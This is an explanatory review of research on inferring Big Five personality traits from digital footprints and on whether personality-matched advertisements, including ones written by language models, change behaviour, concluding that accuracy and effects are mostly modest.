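The formula converts a correlation r into the angle whose cosine is r, which is 90 degrees when r is 0 and 0 degrees when r is 1. Dividing the angle by 180 gives the chance that the model and the questionnaire rank the two people differently. For r = .34, the angle is 70 degrees, so the rankings differ 39% of the time and agree 61% of the time. For r = .22, they agree 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement rate is also the chance of placing one person on the correct side of the average.

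*What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) recommends dividing people into thirds, because most people think of themselves as low, medium or high on a trait. If a model with r = .34 places someone in the top third for extraversion, there is a 47% chance that their own questionnaire score is also in the top third, compared with 33% by guessing, and a 20% chance that it is in the bottom third. A prediction of "medium" is barely better than guessing, since it is right 35% of the time.

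So most people whom such a model labels highly extraverted are not. Mõttus points out that "someone high in x is likely to be high in y" is true only when the correlation is above .40, and then only barely.

The table compares the two benchmarks with three correlations that Mõttus gives for ordinary questionnaires.

| What is compared with a self-report score | r | Two people ordered correctly | Top third, correctly placed | Average of the top tenth |
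|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful (guessing) | 0 | 50% | 33% | 0 |
| Inferred trait, ordinary case | .22 | 57% | 42% | 0.39 |
| Inferred trait, good Facebook model | .34 | 61% | 47% | 0.60 |
| Ratings by someone who knows the person well | .50 | 67% | 55% | 0.88 |
| A different questionnaire for the same trait | .70 | 75% | 66% | 1.23 |
| The same questionnaire two weeks later | .90 | 86% | 80% | 1.58 |

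The last column shows the average trait score, in standard deviations above the mean, of the tenth of people who score highest on the second measure. The top tenth on any bell-shaped score average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that score, and their average on the trait is r times as much. For r = .34 this gives 0.60.

This is accurate enough to be useful for reaching large groups. Suppose a company picks the 100,000 most extraverted of its million users by inferred trait. About 73,000 of them will be above average in extraversion, compared with 50,000 if it had picked at random. The other 27,000 will be more introverted than average, which hardly matters if the company is advertising a festival but is unfair to them if it is deciding who gets a job interview. Marengo and Montag likewise conclude from their average that the predictions are not accurate enough to assess individuals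 but may be useful for groups.

Predictions weaken further when an inferred trait is used to predict an outcome such as job performance. Mõttus puts the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance at about .25, so if an employer picks applicants in the top third for conscientiousness, 44% of them will be in the top third for performance. If the employer used inferred conscientiousness instead, which correlates .34 with the questionnaire score, the expected correlation with performance would be about .34 × .25, or .085. The 44% would fall to 37%, only slightly better than the 33% expected from picking applicants at random.

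### Does a computer know you better than your spouse?

Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell published the best-known claim about accuracy in 2015. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, a computer needed ten Likes to predict someone's personality more accurately than a work colleague could, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse.

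The participants in that study filled in a 100-item Big Five questionnaire about themselves. A Facebook friend, who could be a spouse or a colleague, described them by answering ten items, and a model estimated their traits from their Likes. On average, the model's estimates had a correlation of .56 with the participants' own answers, and the friend's ratings had a correlation of .49. The difference is real but modest. The model would correctly pick which of two people scored higher on a trait in about 69 of 100 pairs, and the friend in about 66.

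The .56 isn't comparable with the average of .34 for Facebook. Marengo and Montag's table lists the same study with correlations of .38 to .51 for the five traits, which average .43.

Few people have 300 Likes. The university gave the average as about 227, enough for the computer to judge personality more accurately than a parent but not than a spouse. That average is misleading because a few people like thousands of pages. With 68 Likes, the median in the 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues, the computer would have been more accurate than a colleague and slightly less accurate than a friend.

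The test also favoured the computer in some ways. The model was trained to predict how people see themselves, and its accuracy was also judged against how people see themselves. A friend may know that someone who claims to be adventurous often cancels trips, but rating that person as less adventurous would lower the friend's accuracy score.

The friends also rated only ten items, two per trait, and Di Cursi and colleagues note that short questionnaires generally give weaker results. On the full BFI-2, ratings by close acquaintances correlated with self-reports at .56, the same as the computer's headline figure. The people and the questionnaire were different, so the match is not conclusive, but it suggests that a longer questionnaire would have closed much of the gap between the friends and the computer.

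Questionnaires are also an imperfect yardstick because people judge themselves against those around them, which may make the computer's predictions look less accurate than they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All* describes this "reference group effect". Someone with very tidy friends may rate themselves as disorganised, while a fairly messy student in a messier dormitory may feel well organised. Youyou and her colleagues suspected that this hides similarity between friends and between partners. When they measured personality from Facebook behaviour instead, friends and couples were alike. The digital measure could have been nearer the truth, but friends also share tastes and ways of talking, so a model based on Likes and posts would give them similar scores even if their personalities differed.

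The 2015 paper also reported that the computer's estimates predicted several life outcomes, such as substance use and political attitudes, better than the friends' ratings did. This check is valuable because it doesn't rely on the questionnaire. However, Likes give the model direct information about some of these outcomes, since someone who likes a politician's page has more or less stated a political attitude.

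In the wider literature, human judges do better than computers. *Digital data and personality* also pools 30 samples in which people rated the personalities of 24,124 others. Their ratings correlated with self-reports at between .38 for neuroticism and .57 for openness, against an average of .30 for computers. The humans and computers judged different people, so this comparison is not a fair one, and neither was the one in 2015. Still, it gives little reason to expect an ordinary model to predict someone's personality more accurately than their spouse could.

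### Why reported accuracy is often too high

Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 recent papers, 218 of which built a prediction model. Only 44 of these, about a fifth, explicitly reported using separate data to fit the model, choose between versions of it, and test the final one. Twenty-four of the 44 gave results that could be converted to correlations. From these, Novikov and colleagues concluded that the credible upper limit for accuracy was a correlation between .42 and .48, depending on the trait. Most of the higher figures that have been reported are odd in some way.

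One study reported accuracy of 95% to 100% on all five traits, although people's own scores don't match that closely when they take the same questionnaire twice. Markovikj and colleagues (2013) reached correlations of .59 to .71, but with only 250 people and, according to Marengo and Montag, without testing on anyone new. Schwartz and colleagues tested their models on more than 18,000 new people and got correlations of .31 to .42.

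Surprisingly, Marengo and Montag found no significant difference between the studies that tested on new data and the six that didn't. But results varied widely among those six, with average correlations across the five traits ranging from −.14, in a study of 69 people, to .67. With so few studies and such varied results, the comparison could hardly have detected a difference, so it doesn't show that testing on new data is unnecessary.

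Test data that look new sometimes overlap with the training data. First Impressions, a popular video dataset, contains 10,000 clips cut from about 3,000 videos. Novikov and colleagues report that more than 80% of its validation and test clips come from videos that also supplied training clips. As with the PersonalityScanner clips, a model could do well by recognising people. A widely used set of about 2,500 student essays probably has a similar problem, with more than one essay by some students.

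Reusing one small dataset causes a subtler problem. Almost 30 of the papers that Novikov and colleagues reviewed used the same public fragment of myPersonality, with 250 people. Imagine 30 equally good models, each of which would be right 55% of the time in the long run. Tested on 250 people, they would score a little above or below that by luck, and the best of the 30 would score about 61%. Journals and readers tend to notice the best. (The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. They overlap in practice, so the gain from luck is smaller.)

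The meta-analyses by Marengo and Montag and by Novikov and colleagues don't remove this bias, because both used the most accurate model when a study tried several for a trait.

Accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. Some datasets contain strangers' impressions of people's personalities instead of self-reports. In one set of liked photographs from Flickr, models predicted self-report scores at .22 to .28 and strangers' impressions of the same people at .54 to .70. The strangers had formed their impressions from the same photographs the models analysed, so the models only had to learn how people react to pictures. Language models have also had easier tests of this kind. According to *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), earlier evaluations relied largely on invented texts or on labels from crowd workers.

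Finally, studies use the word "accuracy" for several different measures. For First Impressions, it usually means 1 minus the average error. If scores run from 0 to 1 and people are typically 0.12 from the average, a program that gave everyone the average score would be "88% accurate". Other studies leave out people with middling scores and classify only the extremes. With r = .34, a model that is right 61% of the time for everyone is right about 67% of the time for the top and bottom quarters, so a reader comparing the two figures could mistake them for a difference between models. Di Cursi and colleagues also found that studies of language models often don't report how the trait scores were distributed, so readers can't tell how well a program that gave everyone the same score would have done.

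### Why it is sometimes too low

Measurement error in the questionnaires lowers the accuracy figures, as it did in the interview studies. The correlation between predictions and questionnaire scores can be no higher than the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Novikov and colleagues cite retest reliabilities between .67 and .85 for the Big Five, so the highest possible correlations are between .82 and .92.

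Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling shows how the model would do against a perfect questionnaire. The Facebook average of .34 rises only to between .37 and .41. The correction is much larger for a short test, such as the one in the 2013 Likes study. That test's retest correlation of .50 for openness gives a ceiling of .71, so the model's .43 becomes .61.

Mõttus considers this correction sensible for the trait being predicted, because the aim is to predict the person's real trait, not their score on one afternoon. He doesn't extend it to the predictor, because a company has to work with the model it has, including its noise.

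### How much is just age and gender?

Both meta-analyses of social media found that predictions were better when the model also had demographic information. *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media* (Settanni, Azucar and Marengo, 2018), a companion analysis that included well-being and intelligence, found the same. Marengo and Montag estimate the gain at .24, with a margin of error from .05 to .44, which is implausibly large. Their studies with demographic data include some of the least careful, such as Markovikj's, which did not test its model on new people. But some gain makes sense, because older people tend to be more conscientious and women tend to score higher on neuroticism.

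Models that aren't given demographic data can often infer it, so some of their accuracy in predicting personality may come from estimating age, as may have happened among Battlefield 3 players. Conscientiousness correlated with age at up to about .20 in that group. If the same held on Facebook, where predictions from Likes correlated with actual age at .75, a model that used Likes only to estimate age could predict conscientiousness with a correlation of .75 × .20 = .15. The actual correlation was .29, so age alone could account for about a quarter of the variance explained.

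To find out what the digital footprint adds, researchers would have to compare each model with one that uses only age and gender. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 papers and found none that tested whether inferred traits add anything to other measures.

### Is it still the same trait?

With a correlation of only .34, the inferred trait may largely reflect something other than the trait it is named for. One warning sign is that inferred traits overlap with each other more than questionnaire scores do. When Calefato and colleagues (2019) used a ready-made tool to score software developers, two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in all five traits. In some studies that Novikov and colleagues examined, an inferred trait was more closely related to other inferred traits than to the questionnaire score it was meant to reproduce. Such a model may be measuring something broad,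 such as how cheerful someone's posts are, rather than five distinct traits.

Lynn and colleagues (2020) compared the pieces of text that a model and two personality researchers picked as most revealing. Their choices agreed for openness and agreeableness, but no better than chance for the other three traits. The model or the researchers may be at fault, but either way nobody can easily check the model's work by reading the same posts.

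The difference matters when someone uses an inferred trait in place of the real one. In the hiring example, the correlation with job performance shrank from .25 to .085 because the model's errors were random. Systematic errors can be worse. Novikov and colleagues show that an inferred trait can correlate −.5 with an outcome even when it correlates .5 with the real trait and the real trait correlates .5 with the outcome. This happens if the outcome depends on exactly the part that the model gets wrong. For example, a model might treat early phone use as a sign of conscientiousness and so overrate people who work early shifts. If tired shift workers do badly in the job, an employer who used the model to select conscientious people would choose worse workers.

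That example is extreme, and real cases are usually milder. Novikov and colleagues cite a collection of published results in which, when a trait and its stand-in correlated at .3, their links with an outcome differed by less than .1 in 45% of cases. The links differed by more in the other 55%, so it is unsafe to assume that an inferred trait will predict whatever the real trait predicts.

### Which people do the models work for?

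Most of the evidence comes from young people in a few rich countries. Of the 21 phone studies, nine recruited in the United States, six in Germany, two each in China and Switzerland, and one each in Canada and Iran. Participants were 26 on average, and the oldest sample averaged 40. Eight studies didn't fully report age or gender. Most of the Facebook studies covered English speakers, which Marengo and Montag say prevented them from examining cultural differences. It is unclear how well these methods work for retired people, because hardly anyone has tested them on this group.

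A few studies have compared accuracy across groups. Gladstone and colleagues (2019) inferred personality from people's spending records. Accuracy didn't depend on age, salary or total spending, but the model predicted poorly for people in highly deprived areas. One plausible reason is that people with little money spend most of it on rent and food, so their spending reveals less about their personality. Gilpin and colleagues (2018) predicted strangers' impressions of speakers' personalities from voice recordings and found that accuracy differed between men and women, and between journalists and other speakers.

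There is little evidence on how well the predictions work across languages, but it is not discouraging. A model trained on two languages together did better on three of five traits than one trained on a single language. Di Cursi and colleagues also describe a test on Chinese counselling conversations in which two language models reached correlations of .3 to .5. This suggests the approach isn't limited to English, although the report of the test gave no details of the texts or the distribution of scores.

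A trained model is usually less accurate on a different kind of text. An and Levitan (2018) trained one model on Facebook posts and another on transcribed speech, then tested each on the other kind of text. Accuracy fell from 67% to 60% in one case and from 61% to 53% in the other, which was still no worse than the baseline. In a harder test, Akrami and colleagues (2019) trained a model on forum posts labelled by psychology students and applied it to texts by people with self-report scores. The variance explained was negative for every trait, which is possible on new data and means that predicting the average score for everyone would have been more accurate.

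Studies that report only correlations can miss this sort of failure, because correlations ignore constant errors. A model that predicts extraversion might rank people equally well within two groups but score everyone in one of them half a standard deviation too low, perhaps because they write in a second language. If a company then selected people using a cutoff that 10% of the first group passed, fewer than 4% of the second group would pass, even if the two groups were equally extraverted.

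### Do the models improve, and do the scores last?

Accuracy has not clearly risen over the years. Among the phone studies, accuracy was not related to year of publication for any trait. In the social media meta-analyses, Novikov and colleagues noticed that several older papers reported much higher accuracy than newer ones. The most likely explanation is that early studies were smaller and less strict about testing, so better models have raised the figures while better methods have lowered them. In the Facebook studies, accuracy rose with sample size, but mostly among studies with fewer than 1,000 people.

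Researchers have also rarely tested whether a person's inferred score stays the same from month to month, though this is easy and needs no new questionnaires. Novikov and colleagues found only one study that did it in the usual way. Li and colleagues (2019) inferred traits from recordings of brain activity and repeated the recordings 19 to 78 days later. The two sets of inferred scores were related for every trait, but less closely than two sets of questionnaire scores.

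## Do messages matched to a person's traits change behaviour?

In psychological targeting, a sender infers people's traits and sends each person a matched message, whose wording or appeal suits their trait scores. An advertiser might promote the same face cream to introverts as part of a quiet evening at home and to extraverts as preparation for a night out.

Three conditions must hold for messages matched to inferred traits to change behaviour. If the trait is introversion, most people labelled introverts must be introverted, and introverts must respond better to a quieter message. That response must also lead to an action, such as a purchase or a vote, that an ordinary message would not have produced. Few experiments test all three conditions. Most measure traits with a questionnaire instead of inferring them, and many only ask how persuasive a message seems.

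### Three Facebook campaigns

The best-known test, reported by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find pages whose fans scored especially high or low on a trait. For example, liking "Stargate" or "Computers" pointed to introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" pointed to extraversion. The researchers then aimed advertisements at people who liked those pages.

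One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer's products only to women. The researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. A second campaign did the same for a crossword app, using openness instead of extraversion. The table gives the results, with rates calculated from the published counts.

| Audience | Advertisement written for | People reached | Clicks per 100,000 | Purchases or installs | Per 100,000 |
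|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty) | Introverts | 762,197 | 346 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts (beauty) | Extraverts | 762,218 | 356 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (beauty) | Extraverts | 814,308 | 316 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts (beauty) | Introverts | 791,270 | 307 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (crossword) | Low openness | 18,210 | 1,625 | 174 | 956 |
| Low openness (crossword) | High openness | 8,926 | 1,255 | 37 | 415 |
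| High openness (crossword) | High openness | 29,277 | 1,458 | 140 | 478 |
| High openness (crossword) | Low openness | 27,763 | 1,063 | 149 | 537 |

The paper's headline figures are up to 50% more purchases and up to 40% more clicks. The purchases figure comes from the beauty campaign, where women who saw a matched advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy. Of every 100,000 women, 15.1 bought something after seeing a matched advertisement and 9.8 after seeing a mismatched one, a difference of about one purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Matching can still be worthwhile for the retailer, because each purchase cost it about £8 in advertising with a matched message and £10 to £16 with a mismatched one.

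The clicks figure comes from the crossword campaign. In the beauty campaign, matching made no difference to clicks, so the whole gain came from what women did after reaching the shop's website.

Both headline figures compare matched advertisements with mismatched ones, but a company has no reason to send extraverts' advertisements to introverts. Its realistic alternative to matching is to send everyone the single advertisement that works best. If the two beauty audiences were the same size, matching would sell to 15.1 people per 100,000 and sending everyone the introverts' advertisement would sell to 13.6, so matching would bring in 11% more buyers. Even that gain could be due to chance, since it rests on the difference between 117 and 90 purchases among extraverts (p is about .09).

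By the same calculation, matching did worse for the crossword app than showing everyone the advertisement written for people low in openness. About 746 per 100,000 people would have installed the app if everyone had seen that advertisement, compared with 717 with matching. Even people high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing that advertisement, so it was probably just more effective overall.

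The third campaign promoted a bubble-shooting game to fans of similar games, who were somewhat introverted on average. The company's usual text began "Ready? FIRE!", and the researchers replaced it with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Installs rose from 324 to 374 per 100,000. This campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new text may have done better because it appealed more to everybody, not because it matched the audience's personality. The researchers report further analyses suggesting that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

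### Who saw which advertisement?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software may have produced the results. An advertiser picks an audience, but the software decides which members see each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. Women in the same audience were therefore not randomly assigned to see the introverts' or the extraverts' advertisement.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that only women who regularly buy cosmetics online respond, and that 80 in every 100,000 of them buy, whichever advertisement they see. If regular buyers make up 10% of the women who see one advertisement and 20% of those who see the other, sales will be 8 and 16 per 100,000 viewers. Introverts in the real campaign showed the same gap between the two advertisements, but in this example matched wording persuaded nobody.

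*Reply to Eckles et al* agreed that such software can threaten field studies in general but considered it unlikely to explain the researchers' own pattern of results. This argument is reasonable, because the software would have to find better customers for the introverts' advertisement in one audience and for the extraverts' advertisement in the other. A general tendency to find good customers for one advertisement would not be enough.

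But Facebook's software might do exactly that, since it uses an advertisement's content to predict who will find it relevant. *Discrimination Through Optimization*, an audit of Facebook's advertising, showed that real job and housing advertisements reached audiences skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser had set neutral targeting. Both the content and the budget contributed to the skew. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matched advertisement and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one. Chance can't produce a gap that large, so unless the researchers gave the two advertisements different budgets, the software delivered them differently.

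The 2017 data can't show whether the wording persuaded people or the software found people who were already likely to buy. An advertiser who only wants sales may not care which happened, but the difference matters a great deal when asking whether matched wording changes behaviour.

Sharp and colleagues, a team of marketing researchers, raised a different complaint. According to SmartCompany's *No guarantee of higher click-through rates*, they pointed out that few people clicked at all and that some mismatched advertisements got more clicks than matched ones, as the table shows for introverts in the beauty campaign. They took the findings as a refutation of psychological targeting, a conclusion that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected in *Reply to Sharp et al*. Refutation seems too strong, because purchases matter more to a shop than clicks, and the mismatched advertisements sold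 less in both audiences.

### Advertisements written by language models

Language models have made it much less work to write a separate message for every kind of person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT for advertisements with prompts as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In seven experiments with 1,788 people, they checked whether people's questionnaire scores predicted their responses to these messages. Because the trait scores came from questionnaires, the experiments test the matching of messages to traits and, to some extent, people's responses, but not the inference of traits from online behaviour.

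In the first experiment, 120 people compared an advertisement written for people high on a trait with one written for people low on it. For each standard deviation of extraversion, preference for the extraverted advertisement rose by 0.40 standard deviations. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, and agreeableness had no reliable effect. In a repeat with 471 people, the three effects shrank to 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20, as often happens in larger follow-up studies. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit certain personalities made no detectable difference. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result from other experiments.

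Across all seven experiments, 20 of the 33 effects tested were significant and 30 went in the expected direction. Matching had a clearer effect on ratings of persuasiveness than on how much people said they would pay. In one experiment, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted advertisement. In a stricter, preregistered experiment, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement. Matching still raised the ratings but had no significant effect on the price they said they would pay.

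Only the last experiment compared matched advertisements with generic ones. The researchers had personality scores for 297 people from earlier studies, and used ChatGPT to write advertisements for each person's most distinctive trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who first saw a matched advertisement said they would spend $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. For Nike trainers, the difference was about $5 and not significant. Both results are amounts people said they would spend, not actual purchases. The experiment also left out agreeableness, because earlier tests had found no effect for it, and neuroticism, so it tested matching only on the traits where it works best.

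Language models have probably removed the cost of writing as an obstacle to matching messages to personality. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had 400 people compare advertisements that a model and human experts had written for open or neurotic readers. People chose the model's 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. A second experiment, with 800 people, used general techniques such as appeals to authority or popularity instead of personality, and people chose the model's advertisements 59.1% of the time. Neither experiment shows that matched advertisements work better than unmatched ones, but if a model can write better advertisements for everyone, personalised ones also have stronger competition.

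### From ratings to votes

The consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed, probably with considerable exaggeration, to sway voters by matching messages to their personalities. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether such matching works for political advertisements and whether a language model could automate it. British participants each rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements from 1 to 5 and answered the BFI-2 questions on openness.

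The team scored each advertisement for openness, using a text-scoring model it had built from Reddit users' reading. It then calculated the distance between each advertisement's score and each reader's in standard deviations. For example, a reader one standard deviation above average and an advertisement one below are two apart. The figures below are the change in rating for each extra standard deviation of distance.

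| Advertisements | People | Effect of distance on the rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook advertisements | 440 | −.07 | −.09 to −.05 |
| Real Facebook advertisements, repeated | 804 | −.08 | −.10 to −.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | −.01 | −.02 to .00 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | −.03 | −.04 to −.02 |

The effects are small, and smaller for ChatGPT's rewrites than for the real advertisements. Their margins of error are also probably too narrow. Each person answered six questions about each advertisement, and the analysis counted every answer as a separate observation (about 48,000 in each of the larger studies), even though a person's six answers about one advertisement are mostly the same. In the worst case, the true margins would be about 2.4 times as wide (the square root of six). The effects for the real advertisements would still be distinguishable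 from zero, but the effect for ChatGPT's rewrites would not.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can add up in a large population. They simulated switching people from typically mismatched advertisements to perfectly matched ones, and counted someone as persuaded if their rating was above 3, the middle of the scale. They concluded that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000.

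The number is easy to reconstruct. If people's openness and the advertisements' openness both follow bell curves, the typical distance between a person and a random advertisement is 0.95 standard deviations. Ratings fall by 0.07 of a point for each standard deviation of distance, so removing that distance raises a rating by about 0.07 of a point. If ratings centre on 3 with a standard deviation of about one point, this moves about 2.6% of people from just below 3 to above it. A voter whose rating rises from 2.97 to 3.04 counts as persuaded, although so small a rise is unlikely to have changed their vote.

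The simulation also assumes that the campaign knows everyone's openness exactly, and that the alternative is showing people advertisements at random. If the campaign instead inferred openness from people's online comments, with the correlation of .39 that the same team reached with Reddit users, the typical distance between a reader and the advertisement chosen for them would be 0.62, because the inference is often wrong. If it sent everyone the same advertisement of average openness, the typical distance would be 0.67. Inferring openness would therefore reduce the distance by only 0.05, compared with 0.95 in the simulation, and the estimate of 2,490 people would fall to about 140.

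Those 140 people would still only have rated an advertisement slightly higher. The researchers defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasiveness correlated .41 with people's attitudes or intentions. Ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to which of two messages will do better, but we can't use them to calculate how many votes a message would change. The researchers also cite 59 randomised experiments by Coppock and colleagues in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of who sent or received them. In a real election, rival campaigns could use the same technique, which would cancel out part of any gain.

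The 2,490 is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many more people might rate an advertisement above the midpoint. Another figure in the paper, 11,405 per 100,000, compares the worst possible match with the best. That figure applies only to people at one end of the openness scale who would otherwise have seen an advertisement written for the other end.

### Some wording suits the topic, whoever reads it

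Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, suggest why matching works in some experiments but not others. In their first study, 189 people in China compared pairs of advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination, which GPT-4 had tailored to openness or conscientiousness. Matching worked in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, where conscientious people preferred the vaccine message tailored to conscientiousness.

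The model had changed the content along with the tone. Its smartwatch text for open-minded readers described the watch as "a timepiece of art" and barely mentioned what it does, while the text for traditional readers listed health data, calls and payments. So people were choosing between texts that differed in strength of argument as well as style.

When the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same functions in both versions, a matching effect appeared in nearly every comparison. The gap between people high and low on the trait was 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. In a further study with 210 people and five new topics, the matching effect was significant in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the 18 comparisons came from only six pairs of messages, each rated on three similar questions.

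The topic affected preferences about as much as matching did. On average, people preferred extraverted wording for a music festival and warm, agreeable wording for disaster relief. For the festival, the preference was 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from neutral. The largest matching gap in the study was 0.68, which would put introverts about 0.34 below the average. Even they must have preferred the extraverted advertisement, so sending them a quieter one would have been a mistake. The crossword campaign seems to have had the same problem with its advertisement for open-minded people.

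These results come from ratings by young people, nearly all with degrees, who saw both versions side by side. Someone scrolling past a single advertisement cannot compare the two versions, so the effects of matching are probably smaller in practice.

### Conversations and repeated messages

Conversation should suit personalisation better than advertising does, because a chatbot can change its argument as it learns what the other person thinks. In a widely cited experiment, Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate people online. Meguellati and colleagues report that when GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in about two thirds of trials. The researchers supplied this information, which covered facts such as age rather than personality, so the debates did not test whether a chatbot can infer such information itself.

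Other experiments are less favourable. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) sums up several large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. It also describes experiments in which varying a charity chatbot's emotional language or expressed personality changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they felt, but did not consistently change whether they donated. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a test of personalised chatbots that encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour. Tests with simulated users predicted a large benefit from personalisation, but real people who talked to the personalised chatbots behaved no differently from those who talked to an ordinary one.

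The survey also describes an experiment in which personalisation alone could do worse than a simple baseline, but became highly effective when the model used it to decide how to present statistics to each person. This fits the smartwatch results, where tailoring helped when the message already had a good argument. Most of the evidence on conversations is still limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear overall difference between language models and human persuaders, and called for systematic tests of personalisation and interactivity.

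A personalised message can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals tailored to demographic groups. Personalised appeals raised donations in only one of its two experiments, and appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both.

Many inferred traits are wrong, which reduces the benefit of matching messages to them. Even a good Facebook model puts only 61% of people on the correct side of the average. If a wrong match loses as much as a right one gains, the sender keeps only 22% of the benefit of perfect matching (61 minus 39), or 14% with a more ordinary model. If right matches gain nothing and wrong ones do harm, as in one of the donation experiments, the sender would do better not to personalise.

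Personalisation might instead work over many messages. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) had 90 people rate messages encouraging them to exercise. GPT-4o wrote the messages with or without each person's Big Five scores. Including the scores did not improve the ratings of individual messages, but people who happened to receive a higher share of messages written using their scores rated the messages as more personal and appropriate overall.

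Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport builds with exposure. That is possible, but the model determined when to send a message, so these shares were not randomly assigned, and people with higher shares may have differed in other ways. Participants also rated all the messages in one sitting, for situations they remembered from the past week, and the study did not measure whether anyone exercised more.

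### Live campaigns with generated messages

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran generated advertisements on Meta's platforms and counted likes, comments, shares and saves. They tailored the advertisements to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55 in Britain, using three separate strategies: changing the tone, adding themes likely to appeal to the group, and emphasising the parts of a newspaper article that would interest it most. Each group's test also included a non-personalised text and an image with no text.

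Personalised advertisements did not get significantly more engagement than the non-personalised one, and some strategies got less from certain groups. The accompanying survey predicted these results poorly. Most groups said they preferred the non-personalised text, but it did no better than the others in the live test. Older adults said they preferred the only strategy that significantly reduced their engagement. Ratings in other experiments may therefore also fail to predict behaviour.

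The campaigns tested age and gender, which the platform already knows, rather than personality. All the advertisements came from one article, and each ran for three days at €20 a day, so a gain of a few per cent could easily have gone undetected. El Fraihi and colleagues point out that, even with Meta's testing tool, the company's software chooses who sees each advertisement within a test group. Eckles and his co-authors raised the same problem about the 2017 study. In a separate test without targeting, the personalised wording alone shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%.

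A trial that avoided Meta's delivery software had a better result. Researchers working with an Indian online shop sent its customers one of three kinds of WhatsApp message. MIT IDE, a digital economy research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that videos of an AI-generated avatar speaking a customised script got 6.5% more clicks than generic videos. The scripts were not matched to personality, and the figure measures clicks, not purchases. Still, 6.5% is a more believable effect of personalisation in the field than 50%.

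### Why one review finds an effect and another finds almost none

Two large reviews seem to contradict each other. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 people on messages matched to people's motives, such as their goals, needs and values. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress networking to people who want contacts and the benefit to society to altruists. The average effect was r = .20, with a margin from .18 to .22. In a simple case where half of everyone is persuaded, that means the matched message persuades 60% of those who get it and the comparison message persuades 40%.

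Perla and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of psychological targeting, covering both the inference of personality and the effects of matched messages. They estimated that the inference explained only about 5% of variance, and found that personality-matched messages had negligible effects on behaviour. Once they controlled for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the effect of the whole process, from digital footprint to behaviour, approached zero.

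The reviews measured different things. In many of the experiments on motives, the researchers created the motive themselves, for instance by putting people in a particular frame of mind before showing them a message. Effects were larger in those experiments than in ones that measured an existing characteristic. They were also larger when the message matched people's situation rather than a lasting trait, and when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives. Psychological targeting has none of these advantages, because it relies on estimates of lasting traits and should be compared with a good generic message. Other kinds of message matching usually have effects below .10.

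The experiments on individual messages also fall short of a full test in different ways.

| Study | Where the trait came from | What the matched message competed with | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2017) | Facebook Likes | A mismatched or standard advertisement | Clicked, bought, installed |
| Matz and colleagues (2024) | Questionnaire | Mostly messages for another trait or trait level | Gave ratings, named a price |
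| Simchon and colleagues (2024) | Questionnaire | Less well matched advertisements | Gave ratings |
| Xu and colleagues | Questionnaire | A message for the opposite trait level | Gave ratings |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | None (age and gender) | A non-personalised advertisement | Liked, commented, shared |

Only the 2017 campaigns cover inference, matching and behaviour together, and their audiences were not random.

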